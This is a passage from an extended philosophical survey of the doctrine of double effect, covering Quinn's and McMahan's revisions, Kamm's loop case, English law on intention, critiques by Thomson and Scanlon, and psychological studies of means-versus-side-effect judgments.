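Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the doctrine so that it no longer depends on an intention to harm. According to *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993), his proposal counts agency as *direct* when harm comes to people at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further his purpose through that very involvement. Agency is *indirect* when the agent intends no such involvement, or when the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm. Direct agency is not always wrong, but it needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency.

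The terror bomber intends his bombs to explode among the civilians, which serves his purpose and kills them, so his agency is direct even if he intends them only to seem dead. The potholers' agency is also direct, because they intend the dynamite to blast the man out of the hole, which serves their purpose and kills him. The tactical bomber intends nothing for the people near the factory, so his agency is indirect.

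Quinn's reason for thinking direct agency worse is loosely Kantian. Besides doing harm, the agent offensively presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. The tactical bomber may care far too little about the people near the factory, but he has no use for them. Quinn also distinguishes cases in which the agent profits from the victim's presence from cases in which the agent removes the victim as an obstacle. His rationale fits the terror bomber better than the potholers, who have no use for the fat man and would rather he were not there. Still, they make much the same presumption when they treat his body as something they are entitled to clear away.

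According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn's proposal is broad enough to count both the soldier who throws herself on a grenade and anyone who uses overwhelming force in self-defense as direct agents. Shelly Kagan points out that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended to harm her. If these acts are permissible, it cannot be because the harm is only a side effect. That counts against the traditional explanation of self-defense, though not obviously against Quinn's proposal.

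Some direct agency is not objectionable. A summons for jury duty, McMahan's example, deliberately involves someone in a trial and restricts her freedom. Quinn therefore limited the doctrine to acts that would violate a right regardless of the agent's intention. McMahan thinks this limit excludes too much. Suppose a passer-by finds an accident victim who will die without first aid, but giving it would expose her to a one-in-ten-thousand risk of a fatal infection. She is permitted to decline because of the risk. A second passer-by does not mind the risk, but she has two friends who need transplants and sees that the victim carries a donor card. She goes to call an ambulance instead of giving first aid, knowing that he will live just long enough for surgeons to use his organs. If the victim has no right to such risky help, Quinn's restricted doctrine gives no special reason to object to what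 she does.

McMahan's own version applies when the agent strictly intends something to happen to the victim that meets one of three conditions. Either it is a harm in itself, the agent believes that it is a harm under another description, or he believes that it is enough, in the circumstances, to cause a serious harm or make one highly probable. This gives "too close" a definite meaning and covers both the potholers and the terror bomber. McMahan also allows for "nullifiers", which cancel the usual objection. These include the victim's consent, the guilt of an attacker, and the fact that the agent intends for the victim only what is her duty, as with the juror.

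Fischer and colleagues argue against Quinn's proposal with a series of cases about bombs in a library. In one case, which involves direct agency, we send Mary to carry off a black box so that it will not destroy some valuable books. We know the box holds a bomb that will almost certainly kill her, and it does. In another case, we carry the bomb away from the books ourselves and leave it on the table where Mary is working. This is indirect agency, because her presence does nothing for us, but it seems just as hard to justify. The comparison does less damage to Quinn's proposal than it seems to, because saving books falls so far short of justifying a death in either case that we may not notice a difference in how much justification each would need. The same problem affects Foot's comparison of the oil merchants and the gravediggers.

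Another of the library cases does expose a flaw in Quinn's definition. We ask Mary to put the books in a steel case, expecting the bomb to kill her while she is there. She forgets her instructions, carries off the bomb instead and dies. What we intended for her never happened, so it did not contribute to her death, and Quinn's definition classifies our agency as indirect. But her forgetfulness cannot make our conduct easier to justify. McMahan's version avoids this result because the classification depends on what the agent intends to happen to the victim, whether or not it happens.

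The hardest case for both versions is that of a bomber whose plane, as it approaches a city, creates an optical illusion that convinces the enemy's leaders that the city is destroyed. The approach also triggers an automatic release of the bombs, which he cannot stop. Nothing that happens to the people below serves his plan. Fischer and colleagues think these deaths are as hard to justify as they would be if his plan required the bombs to explode over the city, and they object that Quinn's distinction makes them easier to justify. A defender of either version could reply that this bomber is not using anyone, and that he acts wrongly if he has a less deadly way to create the illusion. If he has none, and the surrender would save enough lives, he is in the same position as the tactical bomber, which seems an acceptable conclusion.

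In "So Close, Yet So Far" (2015), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reject every recent solution they consider. They conclude that the problem is probably intractable for any doctrine based on intending *harm*. They also suspect that the usual rationale, that people must not aim at evil, is at fault. If "evil" means something wrong, it is circular to say that an act is wrong because the agent aims at evil. If it means something bad for somebody, dentists and surgeons regularly aim at evil. Nelkin and Rickless recommend a related principle that still relies on intention but has a different rationale, much in the spirit of Quinn's.

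Not everyone accepts their conclusion. Stuchlik replied to them in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) and returned to the objection in a 2021 book chapter, *The Closeness Problem*. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the best version of the objection may be a dilemma built from two existing versions, and that nobody has solved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds no clear resolution. For the potholers and the terror bomber, though, McMahan's revision gives the expected answers without an unexplained appeal to closeness. Its drawback is that the doctrine is no longer a simple rule against intending harm.

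### The loop

A case of Thomson's raises the opposite problem, because many people think it is permissible to use the victim. The trolley is again heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where there is one man. This time the side track loops back to the main track, so a diverted trolley would reach the five from the other side if nothing stopped it. Diverting it saves them only because the man is there and is heavy enough to stop it.

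The bystander's plan therefore fails the removal test. By Quinn's definition, he is a direct agent, since he sends the trolley at a man whose body he needs to stop it. But Thomson held that if the bystander may turn the trolley when the tracks do not join, he may turn it here too, because an extra stretch of track cannot make such a large moral difference. A defender of double effect might answer that connecting the rails matters because it gives the man's death, or at least the collision, a role in the plan. That reply is coherent, but anyone who accepts it must forbid turning the trolley in the loop, which most people allow when the tracks are separate.

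Frances Kamm tries to keep both the doctrine and the permission by distinguishing between acting *because* something will happen and acting *in order to* make it happen. In her example, someone wants to give a party for fun, but would not give it if she had to clean up alone. She gives the party because she expects her guests to feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Their indebtedness is neither her end nor her means, but it is not a mere side effect either, since she would not give the party without it. Kamm calls the resulting principle the *doctrine of triple effect*.

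Kamm applies the distinction to the loop. The bystander turns the trolley in order to stop it from hitting the five head-on. Turning it would create a new threat, since it would come around behind them. He goes ahead because the man's body will remove that threat, but he does not turn the trolley in order to hit the man. Kamm concluded from this, in the title of a 2000 paper, that a rational agent "need not intend the means to his end". She counts as a means whatever in fact brings the end about. Her conclusion is consistent with means-end coherence, which requires only those intentions that the agent believes are necessary. Similarly, the doctor with the full hospital knew that her morphine would free a bed, but she did not have to intend that.

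The party case is more convincing than the loop case. A party is fun in itself, and the guests' gratitude only removes an objection to it. Turning the trolley away from the front of the five helps them only if something stops it from reaching the back. The roles Bratman gives to intention suggest a way to check whether Kamm's description fits a particular bystander. Suppose the man on the loop is about to wriggle free, and the bystander could keep him there by locking a gate. If the bystander would lock it, he is planning to make the collision happen and intends it. If he would turn the trolley only when the man is already certain to be in its way, and would do nothing to keep him there, Kamm may be right about him.

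Her distinction does not help the potholers or the terror bomber. The potholers' only purpose in using the dynamite is to blast the man's body out of the hole, so they cannot say that they light it merely because his body will move. The terror bomber likewise has no independent reason to bomb a school.

### Virtual certainty in English law

Courts also have to decide what killers intend, even while philosophers disagree. In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. The potholers' excuse would fail under this rule, because they intended to blow a man to pieces, and that is a really serious injury even if they did not intend his death. Most terror bombers' excuses would fail for the same reason.

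Judges usually leave the word "intention" to the jury's ordinary understanding. Cases are harder when the defendant was aiming at something else. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find intention if he had appreciated a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this test was too broad and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. In such cases, a jury may find intention only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realized this.

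Lawyers still argue over whether a jury that is sure of both points must find intention or is merely allowed to. In 2003 the Court of Appeal heard the case of two men who threw a student off a bridge into a river, although he had told them he could not swim. The court treated foresight of virtual certainty as evidence of intention, not as the definition of it, but added that there was very little difference between the two.

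On either reading, the law relies on the person's certainty that the harm will occur, while double effect relies on the harm's role in the plan. Suppose a man puts a bomb on an airplane to collect the insurance on its cargo. The crew's deaths are no part of his plan, and he would be happy if they parachuted to safety, but a jury could find that he intended to kill them. A jury could find the same of the tactical bomber, who is as certain of the civilian deaths as the terror bomber is, but the law of war protects him from a murder charge. Adopting the rule in *Woollin* would free double effect of the closeness problem, but it would then have no way to distinguish the tactical bomber from the terror bomber.

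English judges can use a broad notion of intention because they can excuse or justify a killing on other grounds. In 2000 the Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could separate the conjoined twins known as Jodie and Mary. Everyone knew that the operation would kill Mary and that without it both girls would die. Two of the three judges concluded that under *Woollin* the surgeons would intend Mary's death, even though they did not want it, and the third disagreed. All three allowed the operation, and the two who found an intention to kill allowed it because it was necessary to save Jodie.

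## Whether intention affects what it is permissible to do

The judges in the case of Jodie and Mary disagreed about intention but agreed that the operation could go ahead. Many philosophers now believe that intention matters just as little to whether an act is permissible. They accept that people intend their means, and that the terror bomber intends to kill, but deny that this intention makes his raid wrong.

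The view that intention does not affect permissibility is fairly new. McMahan wrote in 2009 that until about forty years earlier most moral philosophers had thought the opposite. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he read submissions by younger philosophers who dismissed double effect in a footnote. The first critics were mostly consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, the most influential later critics, are not consequentialists, because both think it can be wrong to treat a person in a certain way even when doing so would have the best results.

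### The pilot who looks inward

In "Self-Defense" (1991), Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs, which will destroy a military target and kill some children. A believer in double effect apparently has to answer that he may if he would be aiming at the target, but not if he would be aiming at the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson writes, in a passage that McMahan quotes. The pilot's question is about the target, the children and the war, and he will learn nothing about them by examining his own mind.

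Thomson makes the same point about medicine. A dying patient in agony wants the only drug that will stop the pain, and the drug will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and is pleased at the thought of being rid of him. That is a serious fault in her, but it would be absurd to make him wait in pain for a doctor with better intentions. Thomson thinks people who appeal to intention confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person doing it has a good character.

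McMahan replies that a pilot who sincerely wants to act permissibly has usually not settled on an intention yet, so he has none to find by introspection. A terror bomber who asks the question already has a reason for bombing, and might want to know whether he may bomb *for that reason*. He may not, and he can understand this without introspection. The advice sounds less strange when it is about plans. He may adopt a plan to destroy the target but not one to kill the children.

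People can even have good reason to examine their own intentions. Holton, in *Moral resolutions, temptation, and the doctrine of double effect*, agrees that asking about an agent's intention would often be absurd. But temptation can corrupt people's judgment, and someone who then considers only the merits of the case may go badly wrong. He does better to return to his earlier resolutions. A commander who once resolved never to attack civilians has reason to ask himself why a target near a hospital suddenly looks so valuable. Checking one's intentions can therefore be a useful precaution, but that doesn't show that the intention itself is what makes the raid wrong.

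Thomson's other well-known case is about Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson asks whether he may give it to her and answers "Surely yes", although she stipulates that he would do so to kill her. If his intention made the act impermissible, morality would apparently require him to let her die.

McMahan says that Alfred may not give his wife the cure in order to kill her, but may give it to her with an acceptable intention, and may even be required to. Alfred, however, thinks the cure is poison, so he can see no acceptable reason to give it to her. McMahan attributes this difficulty to Alfred's false belief. A loving husband who reasonably mistook the cure for poison would raise the same puzzle, since giving it to his wife would be permissible given the facts but impermissible given his belief. *Intentions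 and Moral Permissibility* similarly argues that in several of Thomson's, Scanlon's and Frances Kamm's cases, other features distort people's judgments about the bad intentions.

McMahan also accepts that if the cure is so rare and expensive that Alfred has no duty to give it up, we should encourage him to give it to his wife, even though he will believe he is murdering her. Thomson considers this consequence shameful. McMahan argues that people are responsible mainly for their own intentions and have comparatively little reason to prevent other people's bad ones. Similarly, he thinks a commander with a justified target may send a skilled pilot who only wants to kill the children instead of a well-meaning pilot who would probably miss, although the skilled pilot acts impermissibly.

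### Using a principle to decide and using it to criticize

In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), Scanlon tries to explain why intention seems to matter. Someone deciding what to do uses a moral principle to find out which considerations count for and against an act, and other people can afterward use the same principle to criticize how that person decided.

Suppose a man breaks a promise because he can make money by doing so. His critics can rightly say he was wrong to treat his own profit as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he should keep his promise, it would have been odd to reply, "Because otherwise you would be acting for profit." The right answer is that he promised. That is also why the act was wrong, although his greed explains what was wrong with his reasoning.

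Scanlon treats the bombers in the same way. In war, soldiers may use deadly force that would normally be wrong, provided it serves a military objective, they take care to limit civilian casualties, and the expected casualties are proportionate. A munitions plant is a military objective, but civilians are not, even if killing them would shorten the war. The terror raid is therefore wrong because nothing justifies an exception to the rule against killing. The terror bomber's reasoning is faulty because he thinks demoralizing the public is a justification. It is easy to mistake this fault for the reason the raid is wrong. If a commander proposes a raid that would destroy a plant and also demoralize the public, the Prime Minister need only ask whether it would be permissible as a raid on the plant.

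Scanlon applies this to a pair of medical cases. In the first, a hospital has enough of a drug to save either one very sick patient or five others with the same disease, and may give it to the five. In the second, only the one patient needs the drug, but if he dies without it, surgeons can save five other people with his organs. Nearly everyone thinks the doctors must treat him. Under double effect, the cases differ because in the second the doctors would be withholding the drug so that he would die. Scanlon argues instead that other patients' need for a drug can limit the hospital's duty to treat someone, while their need for his organs cannot. As a contractualist, he judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, and he thinks nobody could reasonably reject the idea that people have special authority over their own bodies. He admits that he has no full defense of this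 idea, and that Thomson's loop makes it hard to state as a general rule.

Scanlon allows that intention sometimes matters indirectly. For example, a woman listens to a friend explain his strategy for running for office while she secretly intends to run for the same post. A man hears out a distraught friend while planning to turn the story into a comic novel. Both listeners act wrongly if they let the conversation go on, because the speaker would not be confiding in them if he knew what they intended. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon adds that an intention can help predict what someone will do next, and can also affect an act's *meaning*, which is the significance that the reasons behind it give it for other people. A visit to a sick aunt means less to her if her nephew has come to check on his inheritance. But none of this makes a harm weigh more simply because it is intended.

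McMahan's main objection to Scanlon's account of the bombers uses a third bomber. The enemy government holds regular referendums on its unjust war and will surrender if support falls below a certain level. The bomber forces a surrender by killing enough of the war's supporters, without needing to terrorize anyone and without killing more civilians than the tactical bomber would. McMahan argues that military advantage has no value in itself and justifies killing only because it helps the just side win. If civilian deaths are acceptable as a by-product of gaining that advantage, he sees no reason for Scanlon to reject them when they win the war directly.

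Scanlon can reply that killing voters brings no *military* advantage. But then he needs to explain why it matters so much whether an advantage is military, especially since, as Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has pointed out, his rule would apparently permit killing civilians to demoralize enemy soldiers until they desert. A natural explanation is that the civilians' deaths do nothing to further the tactical bomber's aim, but that is very close to double effect.

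Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to what people can choose, and that they cannot choose what to see as a reason. McMahan answers with the example of a man who could easily save a stranger but would gain nothing by doing so. Her need is his only reason to save her, and it does not move him. If he cannot choose to act for that reason, Scanlon's argument implies that he does nothing wrong by letting her die. But people would blame him for not thinking harder about her. A pilot can likewise think about which reasons for bombing are acceptable before he decides what to aim at.

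### Whether the victims can object

Kamm thinks that if a tactical bomber would have been permitted to drop the same bombs on the terror bomber's victims, they have no right to have a pilot refrain from bombing them merely because his reason is bad. They would die in either case. Quinn, by contrast, holds that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm.

McMahan tests Kamm's argument on the distinction between killing and letting die, which Kamm accepts. A woman is about to murder an innocent man. An onlooker could stop her only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of his own bones, so he is permitted not to intervene. The onlooker then realizes that the man's organs could save several other people, and that the murderer might damage them. So he shoots the man in the head, breaking his own bones. The victim would have died at about the same time anyway, so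 the shot leaves him no worse off, but most people would still say he had a right not to be shot.

If so, people can have a right not to be treated in a certain way even when the treatment leaves them no worse off. This removes one objection to the view that intention matters, but it doesn't show that the view is true. The difference between killing and letting die might affect people's rights even if intention does not.

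### Counting each harm once

Consequentialists have a simpler objection. Their method is means-inclusive, but they deny that a death counts for more when it is a means. If *G* is the good a plan does, *S* the harm it does as a side effect and *M* the harm it does as a means, the plan's value is:

*G* − *S* − *kM*

For a consequentialist, *k* is 1. A defender of the weighed version of double effect makes *k* greater than 1. Suppose each bomber saves 150 people and kills 100. With *k* at 1, both raids have a value of 50. With *k* at 2, the tactical raid still has a value of 50, but the terror raid has a value of −50. (A consequentialist would also compare each raid with every alternative, and permit only the best.)

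On this view, terror bombing can be permissible whenever tactical bombing with the same results would be. Jonathan Bennett accepted this, and thought that what the terror bomber does "may be morally all right", provided the bomber takes the civilian deaths seriously and looks for less lethal alternatives. Bennett required the same of the tactical bomber. A consequentialist can give intention a small role by treating a malicious act as a slightly worse event than the same act done from good motives, but one bad motive will rarely matter much compared with a hundred deaths.

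Anyone who wants to condemn terror bombing without appealing to intention needs another objection to it. Thomson assumed that it is almost never necessary for winning a war, which leaves open whether it is wrong when it is necessary. Lionel McPherson has argued that terrorism by groups such as al Qaeda is distinctively wrong because the people they claim to represent have not authorized it. McMahan replies that elected governments ordered the bombing of German cities and of Hiroshima, and that authorization did not make those attacks any less wrong. One could also judge unintended killing as harshly as most people judge terrorism, but that leads to pacifism in practice. McMahan thinks that Thomson's later views commit her to this.

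Some consequentialists distrust the intuition that terror bombing is worse. Thomson and Scanlon cannot dismiss the intuition so easily, because much of their own case against double effect relies on intuitions about pilots, doctors and trolleys.

### One principle or many exceptions

Alison McIntyre and Nancy Davis make a different criticism, which non-consequentialists can also accept. McIntyre's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the standard cases may have little in common except being exceptions to the general rule against causing death. Catholic casuists began with an absolute prohibition, which would rule out self-defense, risky surgery and nearly all warfare if it covered every way of causing a death. Limiting it to *intentional* killing could exempt all these acts on the same ground, which would make a collection of unrelated exceptions look like a single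 principle.

A surgeon performs a dangerous operation on a patient who will certainly die without it, and the patient dies during the operation. Some defenders of double effect say that the surgeon foresaw the risk but did not intend it. McIntyre answers that the surgeon did intend to expose the patient to a risk, because the operation was supposed to help by replacing certain death with a lower risk of death. Likewise, a parent who throws a child out of a burning building intends to expose the child to a risk. Both acts are permissible because they give the patient and the child their best chance. Davis and McIntyre argue that once someone has stated the particular principle that justifies each exception, the distinction between means and side effects adds nothing to the justification.

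McMahan would rather keep one simple explanation than replace it with a list of exceptions that sometimes look ad hoc. Moschella thinks that many critics, including Scanlon, misunderstand double effect because they isolate it from the wider moral theory it belongs to. In such a theory, other principles can explain why surgery and self-defense are worthwhile, and double effect can limit how people pursue them.

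The criticism seems right about surgery, and probably about pain relief, where the patient's consent matters so much. It is less convincing about the two hospital cases. In both, the doctors withhold the same drug from the same patient and save five people. Anyone who rejects double effect still has to explain why the five may benefit from the drug withheld from him but not from his death. Scanlon tries to explain this with his principle about authority over one's body, but that principle probably has something to do with the wrong of using people.

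### Being guided by harm

None of these replies explains why aiming at a harm should be worse than knowingly causing it. Nagel offers an explanation in his 1979 lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*. Aiming at something involves letting it guide what you do, so that you adjust your conduct if you are about to miss it. Someone who aims at an evil, even as a means, must be ready to restore it whenever it begins to fall short. But evil is by its nature something to avoid or reduce, so a person who aims at it is guided in exactly the wrong direction.

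In Nagel's example, a man twists a child's arm to get help for his injured friends. When the child cries, "Stop, it hurts!", the pain he gives as a reason to stop is the man's reason for going on. If it did not hurt, the man would twist harder or try the other arm. People do not adjust their actions in this way to produce a side effect, such as the civilian deaths in the tactical bomber's raid.

The argument also explains why most people think we should avoid evil means even when a neutral means would have equally bad side effects, while nobody thinks we must choose a good means over a neutral one whose side effects are slightly better. Nagel suggests that the counterpart of aiming at evil is aiming *away from* good, as when a revolutionary opposes helping the poor because he wants them to stay angry. He thinks there may also be a weaker constraint against that.

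Nagel considers the objection that the man twisting the child's arm is really guided by the overall good, since he would let go as soon as he had help for his friends. Nagel agrees that this is how things look from outside, where choosing an act is like choosing the best state of the world in a multiple-choice test. But the man is also a particular person causing pain on purpose, and he has to act from that point of view too. Nagel finds no way to reconcile the two points of view and calls the conflict a true dilemma.

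The example of the dentist who prods a sore tooth is another problem for the argument. She is guided by her patient's pain, since she tries the next tooth if the first prod doesn't hurt, yet she does nothing wrong. So being guided by a harm isn't enough to make an act impermissible. At most, it gives a reason against the act, which the patient's consent and benefit easily overcome.

Scanlon might also say that Nagel has only shown that intention predicts conduct. The terror bomber is more dangerous because he will go looking for the children if they have moved. But if they have not moved, and both pilots fly the same course and drop the same bombs, the only difference is that one of them would have followed the children. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* gives a reason to care about that difference even when it has no visible effect. It argues that whether an act is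 permissible depends partly on how it shapes the agent's character, and a man who carries out a plan to kill children may become readier to do it again.

Ralph Wedgwood, who responded to Scanlon's book in *Scanlon on double effect* (2011), offers another rationale in "Defending Double Effect" (2011). He argues that there is normally a stronger reason against an act if its bad effect is intended than if it is not, and he explains this by how deeply the agent is involved. People are more involved in the deaths they cause than in those they allow, and in the effects they intend than in those they merely foresee. This fits McMahan's example of the onlooker who shoots the man, where the man's complaint is about what the onlooker did to him and not about being worse off. But someone who doubts that intention matters can also doubt that it deepens involvement in any way that affects permissibility.

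Victor Tadros argues that, with limited exceptions, it is impermissible to use people as a means. On his account, whether someone is using another person depends on whether their plan gives that person the role of a tool. He defends this view by arguing that causal relations have no moral importance of their own. In an example that McMahan reports, a falling asteroid knocks a trolley away from five people and toward one. In a second version, the asteroid knocks a large man into the trolley's path, and his body saves the five. Neither event seems worse than the other, although one person's death is a side effect of the rescue in the first and its cause in the second. Tadros argues that if causal structure mattered by itself, the first event should be better.

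The example shows that causal structure doesn't affect how bad an event is. It doesn't follow that causal structure doesn't affect what people may do, because rules about permissible conduct don't apply to asteroids. Walen also objects, in *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, that Tadros's view is too harsh because it makes some people guilty of much more serious wrongs than they can plausibly have committed. For example, a bystander might turn a trolley away from five people because he wants the organs of the one man on the side track. His motive is appalling, but it is hard to believe that he murders the man if anyone else could have turned the trolley permissibly.

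Markoc, in a doctoral dissertation at Central European University, concludes that several standard arguments against the relevance of intention are flawed, including the arguments that people cannot choose their intentions and that it would be odd to consult them. He still rejects its relevance because he thinks every attempt to justify it has failed. McMahan puts the burden of proof on those who deny that intention matters. He concedes that he might not think to include intention if he were designing morality from scratch, but he would keep it until someone finds a better explanation of firm convictions, such as the conviction that terror bombing is worse. These arguments do not prove either position.

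### When nobody knows what the pilot intended

*Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* (FitzPatrick, 2003) offers a version of double effect that suits the common situation in which people have to judge an act without knowing what was in the agent's mind. FitzPatrick thinks that Thomson and James Rachels misunderstand the role of intention in the doctrine, and he answers them by distinguishing types of act from tokens. Bombing a certain factory on a certain night is a type of act that any of several pilots could perform, and one pilot's raid is a token of that type.

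On this approach, whether a raid is permissible depends on whether someone *could* achieve a good enough end by it without using the harm as a means. A raid on a munitions factory may meet this condition, and a pilot who asks for advice needs to know only about the factory and the people near it. A raid on a residential district with no military target does not meet it, because the deaths could help win the war only by terrorizing the survivors. Thomson's malicious doctor may give her patient the drug, whatever she hopes for, because relieving his pain could justify it.

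This brings double effect close to Scanlon's account. Both permit the raid on the factory no matter who flies it, and both condemn the raid on the district because nothing justifies it. They differ over why demoralizing the public does not justify it. FitzPatrick can answer that demoralizing the public would require using civilian deaths as a means, an explanation that Scanlon's rule about military objectives seemed to lack.

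Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, argues that a version of the doctrine based on possible intentions leads to contradiction. If a good possible intention makes an act permissible and a bad one makes it impermissible, most acts would be both, since they could be done with either. One can avoid that particular contradiction by holding that a single adequate justification is enough to make an act permissible. But then the terror bomber's raid is also permissible when the factory is next to the hospital, as in McMahan's example. His intention counts against him but doesn't affect whether the raid is permissible, which is Thomson's view.

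Nye's *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* also separates the doctrine from the agent's state of mind, with an "objective" reading that recalls Bennett's objective condition. A case from McMahan shows why such a reading needs care. A pilot bombs a military facility for its military value, but the raid also kills people in the hospital next door, and their deaths terrify the enemy into surrendering before the loss of the facility could end the war. The deaths win the war, yet it is hard to believe that this makes his raid wrong. An objective reading should therefore depend, as FitzPatrick's does, on whether the raid had an adequate justification that did not rely on the deaths, rather than on which effect happened to end the war.

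When the pilot's intention is unknown, Nagel's, Wedgwood's and Tadros's defenses support only a conditional verdict. If he was aiming at the children, there was a stronger reason against what he did, or he used them as tools. This is enough for advising the pilot, who can apply the condition to himself, but an investigator after the raid must infer his intention from evidence such as his orders, the timing of the raid, and whether he changed course when the children moved. *Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect* proposes basing permissibility on what the agent actually believed, but the investigator would then have a similar problem.

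FitzPatrick's version doesn't have this limitation. If the district contained only houses, the investigator can conclude that the raid was impermissible without learning anything about the pilot. If it contained a factory important enough to justify the deaths, she can conclude that the raid was permissible, but she still won't know whether the pilot flew it to destroy the factory or to kill the people next door.

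## How people judge harm used as a means

Much of the dispute about intention relies on firm convictions about cases involving pilots, doctors and trolleys. Psychologists have measured how strongly people hold such convictions and tried to explain where they come from. They find that the distinction between harm used as a means and harm as a side effect influences ordinary moral judgment, but far less than the standard examples suggest.

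### Taking the push out of the footbridge

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment: Testing Three Principles of Harm* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) examines the principles that harming someone by acting is worse than harming them by failing to act, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm is worse when it involves touching the victim. The usual trolley cases cannot separate the last two, because the man on the footbridge is both pushed and used as a means of stopping the trolley.

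*The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Cushman, 2014) reviews this study and later ones. People rate throwing the switch at about 4 on average and pushing the man at about 5, on a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely wrong). Much of that one-point gap comes from other differences between the cases. When experimenters isolate the difference between means and side effects, it accounts for about 0.3 points.

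One pair of cases isolates the difference between harm used as a means and harm as a side effect. Five swimmers are drowning some distance from a boat, and the pilot can reach them in time only by accelerating so hard that his passenger falls off the back and drowns. In the side-effect version, the passenger's fall is just a result of the speed. In the means version, the passenger's weight is slowing the boat, and the pilot has to get rid of him to arrive in time. The pilot does the same thing in both versions, touches nobody, and kills by the same sequence of events, but people judge the means version slightly but reliably worse.

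Cushman recommends the removal test as a handy way to recognize a means, but he does not discuss the fact that the pilot's plan would work even better if the passenger were not there. Like the potholers' fat man, the passenger is an obstacle. The pilot also needs him only to leave the boat, not to drown. So if people are responding to the passenger's role in the plan, they are responding to more than the use of a person as a tool. Their judgments fit Quinn's and McMahan's broad versions of double effect better than a strict rule against intending death.

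Few people seem to know that they draw this distinction. When Cushman and colleagues asked participants to justify their judgments, the participants generally cited the principles about action and contact, but not the one about means. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) gave many people a series of dilemmas online. The pattern of answers was consistent with double effect and varied little by gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion.

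In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues tested the effects of physical force and of harm used as a means separately. According to Cushman's review, they found that touching the victim matters less than *personal force*, the use of one's muscles to move the victim. People think it is just as wrong to push the man off the footbridge with a pole as with bare hands, but less wrong to drop him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch. Personal force and harm as a means each had a small effect alone, but a very large effect together. Cushman adds that personal force seems to make no difference unless the harm is a means.

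The nearly universal reaction to the footbridge case is therefore poor evidence about terror bombing. A terror bomber uses his victims but doesn't touch them, so his raid has only one of the two features that make the push seem so bad. This may be why Di Nucci found no sign of the expected intuition when he tested the bomber case, since a difference of a third of a point is easy to miss.

### The seals and the seaweed

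Some psychologists have suggested that people are really responding to how an agent causes harm. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron proposed that people condemn direct harm more than indirect harm. Pushing someone is more direct than diverting a trolley toward him. Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich proposed that it matters whether the agent acts on the victim or on something else that later hits the victim. Both factors influence judgment, but neither explains the difference between the two boat cases.

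Cushman and Young (2011) also tested the causal explanation using stories with nothing of moral importance in them. In one pair, a pilot speeds off to photograph some seals, and seaweed falls off the back of his boat. Losing the seaweed is a means in one story and a side effect in the other. Participants gave the same answers for both stories when asked how far the pilot had *caused* the seaweed to fall, but they gave higher ratings for the means story when asked how far he had *intended* it to fall.

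This suggests that the moral effect arises in two steps. People see a means as more intentional than a side effect, whatever is at stake, and they judge harm more severely when it seems more intentional. Cushman and Young tested this with stories about failed attempts and accidents. When characters tried to cause harm and failed, participants still judged them more severely if they had planned the harm as a means. When characters caused harm by accident, participants judged them no differently if the harm happened to help them achieve a goal. Ordinary people therefore seem to care whether an agent intends a harm as a means, not whether the harm happens to cause the good effect.

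### The chairman who did not care

On the two-step account, people first decide what someone intended and then use the answer to judge him. Double effect requires the same order. A 2003 study by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggests that people partly reverse it.

Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits. The program will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. In both stories, the chairman says he does not care about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. The program goes ahead and has the predicted effects. Among the people who read about harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 percent of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally.

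In both stories the chairman has the same plan and the same indifference, and the effect on the environment is a side effect. The obvious difference is that one effect is bad. If people call an effect intentional partly because they disapprove of it, they cannot cite that judgment as independent support for their disapproval. For example, whether someone says the tactical bomber killed the children intentionally may depend on whether they already approve of the raid.

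But Knobe's result, now called the *Knobe effect*, leaves open that people can identify an intention without first reaching a moral verdict. Knobe asked whether the chairman acted "intentionally", and Bratman had already allowed that a bomber might kill children intentionally without intending to kill them. Bratman's tests for intention need no moral premise. The chairman would still go ahead if he learned that the program would leave the environment as it was, so he was not aiming at harm in one story or at help in the other. The seaweed case also shows that people can distinguish means from side effects when there is nothing to disapprove of. Knobe's result is a reason to distrust quick answers to the question "Did he do it intentionally?", including a jury's, and to ask instead what the agent would have done if the facts had been different.

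### Moral grammar or a by-product

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, thinks that double effect is part of an innate universal moral grammar. He models this idea on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that children learn to speak so readily because the basic rules of grammar are built into the mind. Mikhail thinks people apply moral rules as they apply grammatical ones, without being able to state them.

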